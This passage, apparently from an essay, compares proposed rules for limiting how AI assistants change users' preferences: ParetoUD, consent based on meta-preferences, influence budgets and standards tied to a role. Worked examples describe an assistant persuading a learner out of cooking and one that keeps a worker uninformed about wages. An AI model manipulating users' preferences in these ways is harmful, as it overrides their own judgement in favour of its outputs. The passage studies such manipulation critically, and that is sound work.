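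Natural shifts reward handles the new mother well, since she would have lost interest in cooking anyway. But it doesn't reward helping people improve on the views they would have reached on their own, and an AI following it would make Derek a miserable poet because he would have kept his ambition. Carroll and colleagues consider this a bad outcome, though they say readers may disagree. A global preference theorist might disagree if being a poet is what Derek most wants from his life as a whole.

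Constrained real-time reward prevents all influence on how attitudes develop. An assistant that followed it could not teach the learner if the lessons would make her fonder of cooking. Privileged reward avoids this drawback if the developers choose the right reward to privilege, but they still face the original problem of how to choose it.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' attempt to allow influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. A policy passes if, for every set of attitudes θ that the person could come to have,

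expected score of the policy by θ ≥ expected score of doing nothing by θ.

Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that cannot be improved by one set of attitudes without being worse by another.

Suppose that doing nothing leaves the learner with toast, which is worth 0 by either set of attitudes. Lessons score 4 by her initial attitudes and 0.5 × 2 = 1 by her persuaded ones, while takeaway scores 3 and 7 respectively. All four scores are above 0, so both policies pass. Persuading her and then ordering takeaway also passes. It has the same scores as takeaway alone because only the dinner counts.

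If she initially minds losing her ambition as much as in the earlier version of the example, persuasion scores −2 by her initial attitudes, which is worse than toast, so the rule forbids it. Persuading her to stop minding would not make it permissible, because a low score by her initial attitudes is still enough to rule the policy out. Each of the other standards either protected her less well or also held her to everything else she first wanted.

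However, the rule also rejects any action she would object to under some other attitude she could come to have. Suppose the assistant is persuasive enough to make her despise home cooking, so that lessons would score −1. Teaching her would then fail the test even if the assistant never tried to make her despise it. The more an AI system could change people, the less this rule may allow it to do for them. For Bob and Diana it allows nothing, since natural Bob objects to exposure and tired Diana objects to nudges. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no useful action passes, developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

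### One calculation, two stories

Every rule in the table treats Bob and Diana alike, because the numbers in their examples are the same. Carroll and colleagues imagine a single system that might help either of them. If it should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, any rule that uses only the scores and how they change will give the wrong result for at least one of them. Developers could write a separate rule for each example, but a general assistant will encounter far too many situations for that.

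To tell the two cases apart, developers would need either a view about what is good for people or further facts about Bob's and Diana's attitudes, such as whether they wanted anyone to change them. Nussbaum thinks we rely on a view about what is good for people when we judge the educational videos.

### Asking people which changes they want

Franklin and colleagues think any ethics of preference change needs facts of this kind. They distinguish two kinds of meta-preference, those about which preferences to have and those about how one's preferences form. A man might want to become fitter and still object to an app that used subliminal messages to make him enjoy running. They think a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

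Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, apply the idea of preferences about one's own preferences to systems that recommend films, music and other content. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out on a whole cuisine. A system that got him to enjoy mushrooms would do what he wanted, while one that prevented all influence on his preferences would leave him with a dislike he doesn't want.

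One proposal is that a system should predict how a recommendation will change a user and ask for consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. The system could also show users the preferences it has inferred. Someone who had watched a few 1970s musicals could then say whether they reflected her taste.

Requiring consent would protect the learner. The assistant would have to tell her that its next few remarks would probably put her off cooking, and she could decline to hear them. But to do this, the assistant must be able to predict how people will change, and the same ability would make it better at manipulating them.

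Ashton and Franklin admit that a system could also influence a person's meta-preferences first and then obtain consent honestly. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, and say nobody knows how easy it would be to change them.

Someone who has already adapted presents a different problem. If an assistant had asked Jayamma whether she wanted information that would probably make her unhappy with her wages, she might well have said no. Respecting her answer would have avoided manipulating her, but it would also have kept her from learning something she might have used.

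### Limiting how far a system may move someone

*Constructive Alignment* also proposes to limit the amount of influence, whatever its content. Let θ<sub>t</sub> stand for a person's preferences at step *t*, π for the system's policy, and π₀ for a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention. The system's influence at step *t* is the distance *d* between the preferences we would expect under each policy:

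Δ(*t*) = *d*(E<sub>π</sub>[θ<sub>t</sub>], E<sub>π₀</sub>[θ<sub>t</sub>])

The system must stay within a total budget *B* and a limit δ<sub>max</sub> at each step:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ<sub>max</sub> for every *t*.

For the learner, we can measure distance by adding up the changes in how much she values each option. Persuasion lowers cooking from 8 to 2 and raises takeaway from 3 to 7, a distance of 6 + 4 = 10. If δ<sub>max</sub> is 4, the assistant may not persuade her fully, however slowly it goes. Suppose it moves her by 1 point a week for four weeks and then keeps her there. The weekly distances are 1, 2, 3 and then 4 every week after that, which add up to 18 after six weeks and 22 after seven. With a budget of 20, the assistant would have to let her drift back before the seventh week. The new mother's change uses none of the budget, because it would have happened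 without the assistant.

This is the only one of Kanwal and Tran's limits that clearly protects the learner. They also forbid a system from making people's factual beliefs less accurate, but the assistant told her nothing false. They forbid it from creating too much conflict between her short-term wants and her deeper commitments, but persuasion may reduce that conflict, as sour grapes does.

The formula's limit at each step restricts how far the person is from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on speed. Even a small permanent change eventually uses up any fixed budget. If good teaching left the learner just 1 point keener on cooking, the assistant would exceed its budget of 20 in the twenty-first week. And because the formula compares expected preferences, it could register no influence from a system that was equally likely to raise or lower her interest by 5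 points.

The formula also doesn't measure whether a change is good. Encouraging the regular to cook counts as a distance of 10, and so does talking the learner out of cooking. Developers can allow for this by changing the baseline. For example, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. To choose another baseline for Jayamma, developers would have to decide what her preferences should have been.

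### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should aim to meet the standards appropriate to its role instead of a person's preferences, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. They think developers already do something like this without saying so. When companies pay people to compare a chatbot's replies, they usually ask which reply is more helpful or less harmful, not what the raters want for themselves.

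A good general assistant, as they describe it, is unsure what the user wants and does not assume that her preferences in one situation apply in another. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice without deciding which is best. It understands the values behind her requests and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might refuse to help her hurt someone.

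This gives sensible answers in the cooking cases. Someone who has agreed to teach cooking should not talk a pupil out of learning because takeaway is less trouble, but should stop teaching her when she has a baby and loses interest. We can judge both cases without working out how much each dinner is worth. Carroll and colleagues find some hope in this, since people often help one another acceptably without a theory of how to assist someone who is changing.

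Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow a user's values to change only in "normatively acceptable" ways, but they grant that it is not obvious how to specify these. For cooking lessons, most people can rely on what they already expect of teachers. Expectations about roles are less reliable under injustice. Many people in Jayamma's village might have said that a good assistant to a married woman would help her accept her place.

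Agreement among the people affected may not solve this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to those whom a system could harm most, partly because they tend to know more about the harm. That is often a good reason to consult them, but Sen argues that deprived people may also have learned to expect too little. A developer who consulted only Jayamma and her fellow workers might hear no objection to an assistant that never mentioned men's wages.

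### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its AI model Claude, which it calls a detailed description of its vision for Claude's values and behaviour. In *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company was moving away from training the model to follow a simple list. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and explains the reasons behind it, because it thinks this is more likely to give Claude good values, though it accepts that Claude will not always live up to them. This approach is close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, and they count earlier training with written constitutions as a step in that direction.

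OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar document, the company's formal framework for how its models behave. ChatGPT also reminds people to take breaks during long sessions, to help keep their time with it "intentional and balanced". A council of experts advises OpenAI on what healthy interactions with AI should look like.

"Intentional" suggests a standard based on the user's own attitudes, while "balanced" and "healthy" suggest one that experts could set. A reminder fits both standards because it gives the user a chance to reconsider and leaves the decision to her. But reminders are meant for long sessions, and in the British trial of friendlier and colder chatbots, people grew sadder about losing the AI even though their daily conversations were short.

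A constitution affects users only through what training does to the model, whereas a break reminder works the same way whatever the model has learned. If a constitution required a model to serve its users' long-term interests, whoever scored the model's replies during training would still have to decide whether talking the learner out of cooking had served hers.

### Whether forbidding influence requires a view of the good

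A defender of attitude-based theories can say that developers do not need an objective list to forbid the assistant from changing the learner's mind. Doctors may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, and we can see why without a theory of which operations are good for people. Similarly, a developer can forbid an assistant to change what people want without their permission, and can refuse to count any approval it produced without permission as evidence of success. The learner's objection is enough to rule out persuasion, whether or not cooking is worth learning. The defender doesn't have to claim that persuasion would make the learner worse off, since one can think that benefit depends on attitudes and also that people have a right to form their own.

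The objective theorist can answer that an assistant changes what people want in almost every conversation. After a good lesson the learner may want a sharper knife, and nobody thinks the assistant should have asked permission first. Developers have to decide which changes are important enough to require consent, and it is hard to see how they could do that without some view of what matters in a life. They could let each user decide, but her answer will reflect what she has already adapted to. If Jayamma declined to hear what men earned, a developer who thought she should hear it anyway would need a reason that did not come from her present attitudes.

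The defender's answer is more convincing about what an assistant may do to someone who knows what she wants and objects to losing it than about what an assistant should bring up unasked. If Jayamma never asked about wages, an assistant that didn't mention them would respect every preference she had expressed, but it would also make her less likely ever to want more.
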